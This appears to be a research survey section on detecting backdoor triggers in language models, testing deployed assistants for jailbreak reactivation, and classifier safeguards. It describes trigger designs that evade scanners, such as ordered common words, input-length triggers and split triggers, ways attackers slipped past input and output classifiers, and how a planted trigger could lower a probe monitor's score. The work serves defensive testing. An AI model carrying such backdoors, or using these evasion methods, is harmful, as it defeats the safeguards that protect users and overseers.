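Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. They say this is partly because models contain many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model switches language when a prompt begins with an instruction to respond in Spanish, and a scanner that looked for any large change would flag this. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for cannot find it.

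Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, say that their scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. This is true of its first two steps, which only collect text and look for repetition. But the last step uses one score designed for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, the two behaviours in the experiment. The researchers say that a tester could design scores for other backdoors, but the tester would need some idea of the behaviour to do so.

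The choice of prompts also matters. For the fixed sentence, the scanner used 27 simple questions. A jailbreak trigger might not change the answer to a simple question, because the model would have answered it anyway. The output would then be no more predictable than usual and no different from the normal reply, so two of the three parts of $L(x)$ would carry little information. A tester would need to include harmful requests, and so would already have to suspect a jailbreak.

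Even a good backdoor can leave traces, though. Microsoft's scanner extracted poisoned examples without being given the trigger, and Khilar's method identified trigger tokens without running the suspect model or knowing what the backdoor did. A tester may therefore be able to find a suspicious string without knowing the backdoor's behaviour, but must know what behaviour to look for to decide that the string is malicious. This is not much of an obstacle for jailbreak triggers, since the tester already knows to look for compliance with harmful requests.

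A search for the trigger can fail even when the behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the activations that produced the known behaviour, then compared those changes with features whose meaning they could interpret. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

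### Triggers that no single token reveals

A scan of single tokens works only if some token has an effect by itself. An attacker can prevent this by training the model to comply when several common words appear in a certain order, and to refuse when they appear separately or in another order. Chen and colleagues describe similar multi-trigger backdoors, which activate only when all the triggers are present. With such a trigger, single words and incomplete phrases score no better than random tokens. A search that replaces one token at a time, like TML's, therefore has no guidance until it completes the phrase by chance.

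If the trigger contains only common words, the tester has a smaller vocabulary to search. Three words chosen from the 1,000 most common can form a billion sequences, which take about 12 days to test at 1,000 a second. With five words, the search takes about 32,000 years. A tester who already knew which five words to use could try all 120 possible orders in less than a second.

Weight comparisons would probably work poorly too, because common words also appear throughout clean training data and a score for each token doesn't capture word order. Khilar's experiments suggest that combining words does not by itself hide a trigger. The method still found the trigger when the training data included harmless phrases that shared a word with it. But the trigger's words were unusual, and none of the harmless phrases listed in the paper contained both words in reverse order.

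A trigger based on input length has no words to find. A model might comply with harmful requests only when the input is longer than 2,000 tokens. A scan that adds one token to short prompts never reaches that threshold, so every candidate appears harmless. If all the prompts were exactly 2,000 tokens long, every candidate would appear to be a trigger. A tester who thought of length could check 20 lengths on 150 requests with only 3,000 replies, but length is one of many properties an attacker could choose, and the tester has to think of the right one.

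Some of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* work without a fixed token. One made the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and a tester who did not suspect a trigger related to him would have no reason to try his name. When a trigger has a meaning, related inputs can also activate the backdoor without the attacker intending it, which helps the tester. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with phrases referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked as triggers, with success rates of up to 97%.

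A trigger can also be split into smaller strings in different parts of a conversation, as in earlier work that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. Testing candidates in single messages would miss such a trigger even if every piece were on the candidate list.

### Later public contests

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a contest with larger models and less familiar triggers. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and a warm-up model with 7 billion. Contestants could download the weights, send prompts and read activations. The announcement, quoted in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, said that prompting each model the right way would cause "dramatically different behavior", but did not specify the behaviour.

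According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, Jane Street later reported that about 15 people had found the warm-up backdoor, three people had found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, and nobody had fully identified the other two. Kruger (2026) claims in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three by 23 March, which conflicts with that report.

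The solved large model's trigger was made of common characters in a particular order. The model worked out the next state of a Game of Life board, a grid of simulated live and dead cells, when the starting board was typed with capital O's and full stops. Neither character is suspicious by itself, so a token scan would have found nothing. The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but that model often reacted to any mention of pi, making this another inexact trigger.

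The contest also produced many false leads, including German text and replies that looked like jailbreaks. tushard found that one model wrote less secure login code when the system prompt gave the year as 2025, but not when it gave 2026. This closely resembled the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. However, a system prompt containing only "Hello." had the same effect, and the official trigger turned out to be the Game of Life board. Changing one detail at a time exposed false leads, as did trying the same prompt on another model. For example, the best candidate for the second model also worked on the first.

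In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a contest announced in July 2026, entrants try to find the exact trigger sentence in one of seven models. Of the other six, five are decoys and one is a teaching model with a published prompt. The organiser reports that every published scanner that could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organiser built the backdoor and ran the scanners, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test.

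## Testing a deployed system for reactivation

Besides the model's weights, a deployed assistant has a system prompt and often a memory, a search tool and separate filters, any of which can help or block a jailbroken state. Outside testers usually can't scan the weights, but they can send messages and judge the replies. This is far too slow for finding an unknown trigger, but it can show whether a suspected phrase reactivates a jailbroken state in the deployed system.

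### The test, step by step

The tester needs the provider's permission, an account reserved for testing, and a collection of requests that the assistant normally refuses but whose answers would do little harm. The test has six steps:

1. Establish the state by supplying the set-up, in the conversation or in saved memory.
2. Confirm the state by checking that the assistant now answers several requests that it refuses in a fresh chat.
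3. Let the state lapse by sending ordinary messages until the assistant refuses such a request again.
4. Confirm the refusal with more requests.
5. Send the candidate trigger in half of the conversations, chosen at random, and a neutral phrase of the same length in the rest.
6. Make a request that played no part in the earlier steps or in the choice of trigger, and have a judge score the reply without knowing which phrase came before it.

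There is no jailbroken state to reactivate if the assistant never complies in step 2, and if it never refuses in step 3, the tester has found persistence rather than reactivation.

The test needs the neutral phrase because any further message, not just the trigger, gives the assistant another chance to comply. Conversations with the set-up give $p_{10}$ when the neutral phrase is used and $p_{11}$ when the trigger is used. Fresh chats without the set-up give $p_{00}$ with the neutral phrase and $p_{01}$ with the trigger.

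A single refusal in step 4 is weak evidence that the state has lapsed. An assistant that still complies half the time will refuse one request half the time, but it will refuse ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Ten refusals in the same conversation would affect later results, however, because in the STAR experiments, a refusal in the history lowered later compliance. If the interface takes the full history with every call, the tester can avoid this by sending ten copies of the conversation, each with a different request, then returning to the original, which contains only one refusal.

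Replies also vary by chance. Park and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable token, so that differences in success came from the system prompt rather than random sampling. A test of a deployed assistant should instead use the product's own settings and send enough requests to average out the randomness.

The provider's safeguards can make later trials different from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company considers higher risk. An account that sends hundreds of harmful requests could well fall into that group. If the tester measured $p_{11}$ last, the stricter boundary might hide a working trigger. Running the four kinds of trial in random order spreads this effect evenly across them, and using several accounts or arranging an exemption with the provider reduces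 it.

Saved memory creates a similar problem, because notes from one trial can influence the next. Xu and colleagues restored their agent's original files after every conversation, and a tester should do the same.

### Repeating the test in other conditions

A trigger that works in one long conversation may depend on text in that conversation, on a saved note or on the weights. The tester can distinguish these sources by removing one at a time. The table shows when a trigger should work if it depends on only one of them.

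| Condition | Set-up in the conversation | Set-up in saved memory | Set-up in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chat, memory on | Works | Works | Works |
| Same chat, set-up removed, memory off | Fails | Fails | Works |
| New chat, memory on | Fails | Works | Works |
| New chat, memory off | Fails | Fails | Works |

An ordinary jailbreak that needs no set-up would also work in every row. Without a clean copy of the model, the tester can't distinguish such a jailbreak from a trigger in the weights.

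If the tester truncates the conversation to remove only the role description, the assistant's compliant answers are still in the context and may be enough for the trigger to work. It is therefore worth cutting the conversation in two places, first just after the role description and then just after the last compliant answer.

When a trigger fails in a new chat with memory on, the cause is also unclear, because the assistant may have failed to write the note, retrieve it or act on it. The tester should check the saved memory after the first chat and, if the provider allows it, the text that the software inserted into the second.

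When the system's filters are on, the test measures whether harmful text reaches the user. A success rate of zero could therefore mean that the model was fully reactivated but a filter caught every reply. Turning the filters off lets the test measure whether the model itself has returned to compliance.

### How much the numbers can show

With separate, independent requests for each of the four rates, the standard error of the reactivation effect is

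$$\mathrm{SE}(R) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{n_{ij}}}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of requests behind each rate. The invented example had rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.70, which gave $R = 0.64$. With 100 requests for each rate,

$$\mathrm{SE}(R) = \sqrt{\frac{0.0099 + 0.0475 + 0.0196 + 0.21}{100}} \approx 0.054$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.535 to 0.745, so chance cannot plausibly explain the effect. Almost three quarters of the uncertainty comes from $p_{11}$, because estimates of rates near 0.5 vary more than estimates of rates near zero. Using half of the 400 requests to measure $p_{11}$ and dividing the rest sensibly would lower the standard error to about 0.046.

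If the assistant tends to answer or refuse a given request every time, making ten requests ten times each gives much less information than making a hundred different requests. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats of the same request, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, and the standard error rises from 0.054 to about 0.126.

Choosing a trigger from many candidates can also distort the result, because a useless phrase may look like a trigger by chance, as in a vocabulary scan. Suppose a tester tries 50 useless phrases on 20 requests each, and the assistant answers 5% of requests whatever the phrase. There is a 55% chance that at least one phrase will seem to unlock four or more requests. The fresh requests in step 6 correct this because the chosen phrase's earlier luck doesn't affect them.

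The formula for the standard error breaks down when the assistant refuses everything, since an observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. The tester can instead ask how high the true rate could be and still produce no failures. For 300 independent trials,

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

gives $p \approx 0.01$. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 1%.

This limit applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. If the 300 trials covered three phrases with 100 trials each, the limit for any one phrase is about 3%. The trials set no limit for an untested phrase, a different set-up, a longer conversation or a later version of the model.

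### Tests that stop at the first success

A test can use long conversations and still measure neither persistence nor reactivation. The STAR experiments counted a conversation as a failure if any reply fully answered the harmful request, so that measure doesn't show what the model did afterwards. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026) ended each conversation at the first successful jailbreak, so it had no later replies to examine.

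The study paired five harmful objectives, such as writing a phishing email, with three models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each of the 15 pairs had one conversation of up to ten rounds. An attacker model, fine-tuned from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, read each reply and wrote the next message. Three judges then scored each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). A median score of at least 4 counted as a jailbreak.

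Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. The second-round jailbreak came after the attacker presented a refused request as a security training exercise. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the opening approach mattered more than continued pressure, at least for these models and objectives. The sample is too small to estimate a general success rate. If the conversations were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate from about 8% to 55%.

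A reactivation test needs conversations in which the model has been jailbroken, and the four that qualified lasted only one or two rounds. The tester could have continued each with ordinary messages until the model refused, then sent a candidate trigger or a neutral phrase. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied at first and settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. This fits the evidence that earlier refusals make later ones more likely, but these conversations can't test reactivation because none of the models had reached a jailbroken state that could lapse.

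Longer conversations might require a different attacker. In preliminary runs of 30 rounds, the attacker model gradually abandoned its objective after about 15 rounds and began thanking the other model for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to training on single messages. A reactivation test should therefore use a fixed script for the trigger and the final request, even if a model writes the ordinary conversation between them.

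The attacker also refused to write an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini. These refusals affected about 7% of Gemini's rounds, since it averaged 8.2 rounds over five conversations, or 41 in total, although the study describes them as three of Gemini's ten possible turns. They are unlikely to have changed Gemini's result much.

*ADVERSA* also has useful findings about its judges, which were the same three models as the targets. All three scored every reply that counted as a jailbreak at 4 or higher. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which wouldn't matter in a reactivation test because both are refusals. Disagreement between 3 and 4 would matter much more. Owiredu-Ashley argues that taking the median protects against one judge's mistake, and it does if the other two are right. But judges can agree and still be wrong, so people should check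 a sample of the replies, including some that the judges scored as refusals.

Each judge saw the objective and the latest reply but not the earlier rounds, so a harmful reply could look harmless if the attacker and the assistant had agreed on substitute words earlier. A judge in a reactivation test should read the whole conversation, perhaps with the trigger and the neutral phrase replaced by the same placeholder so that the judge can't tell which was used.

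### What developers and government institutes report

Developers now publish results from conversations of several turns, but these results mostly answer a different question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes attackers that probe the model, read its answers and change their strategy. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attacks. If each attack had an independent success probability $q$, the pass rate would be

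$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$, the model would pass about 90% of the time against ten attacks and 37% against a hundred. This is a strict test of whether an attacker can ever obtain harmful help. But it gives the same result whether the model complies once and recovers, stays jailbroken, or returns to compliance after a short trigger.

OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than earlier models, even though the attackers differed from those used in its training. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product, so the results apply only to the model itself.

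OpenAI says in its post on Astra's safeguards that it also runs regression tests to check whether jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds are still covered. Such a test could also detect a known trigger, but only if it included the set-up. Sending the trigger alone would measure $p_{01}$, which may be close to zero even for a trigger that works perfectly in the right conversation.

The card also describes safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from several of a user's chats. OpenAI tested the model with it on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. This could help against a jailbroken state that spans several sessions, because the model would see earlier warning signs along with a harmless-looking trigger. However, the test measured how safely the model responded to such warning signs, not whether a lapsed state came back.

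The same model can behave differently in different products. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, and that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made it handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. A reactivation result from one setting may therefore not hold in the other. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also updated its multi-turn test on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new kinds of misuse, which makes scores on that test harder to compare over time.

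Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over several turns. A later trigger would depend on a jailbroken state that lasts several turns, but this finding is evidence of a broad jailbreak, not of reactivation.

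### Safeguards that don't need to know the trigger

A filter that checks the model's answers for harmful content doesn't have to recognise the trigger, so it can catch cases that a trigger filter would miss because the trigger is an ordinary remark or a phrase that nobody has seen before.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic. One classifier, a language model fine-tuned for the task, checks the user's input. Another reads the reply as the main model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and used language models to generate training examples from it. To cover a new kind of harm, they can change the list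 and generate new examples.

In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of compute used by 23.7%.

Human attackers tested a prototype, not the version with low overhead. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

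The human testing also exposed a fault in the software around the classifier, which testing the classifier alone could not have found. One participant seemed to have a universal jailbreak, but the software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply, and a short harmful answer could fit within that limit. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

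Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also found that attackers could evade classifiers that read the input and output separately. Attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or had the model answer in substitute terms that made sense only alongside the request. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the preceding conversation. This design is also better against reactivation, because a reply to a short reminder may depend on terms that the set-up introduced much earlier.

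The combined classifier was more expensive, so the researchers added a cheap first check that decides which exchanges need a closer look. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's own activations. It gives each token a score $z_t$, and training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

A positive score suggests harm. If one of 16 tokens scores 10 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.31, so a single odd token doesn't block a harmless reply. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 would give 0.65.

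The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
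| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. The drop in false refusals is less impressive than the headline comparison with the earlier study's 0.38% suggests, since the researchers' own version of the older design had a false refusal rate of only 0.073%.

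The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than the ranking suggests. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and nobody found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the reward programme found such an attack on the third system either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a more determined group would also fail.

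None of these experiments tested whether a trigger could reactivate a lapsed jailbroken state. The classifiers should still help, since they evaluate the exchange regardless of why the model complied. But they cover only the subjects in their constitution, in this case weapons of mass destruction, so they could miss a reactivated model explaining how to commit fraud.

The probe may also be weak against a trigger planted in the weights, because it reads the main model's activations, which such a trigger changes. If the trigger lowered the probe's score, the exchange would never reach the separate classifier. A tester with access to a backdoored model could check for this by comparing the probe's scores for harmful replies with and without the trigger. In deployment, sending a random sample of exchanges to the separate classifier, regardless of the probe's score, would help reveal such a failure.

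Saved memory needs its own check, because a harmful note can be stored during a session in which every reply is harmless. StateGuard, which reviews changes to an agent's files, can work without information about which later remark will act as the trigger. But even with its best settings, it missed about 5% of risky edits. Xu and colleagues measured this rate in single conversations with a full reset after each, whereas a real memory grows for months. If a filter misses 5% of risky edits and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 risky edits gets through is 64%. After the separate trials, a tester should therefore run some accounts through many sessions without a reset before sending the trigger.
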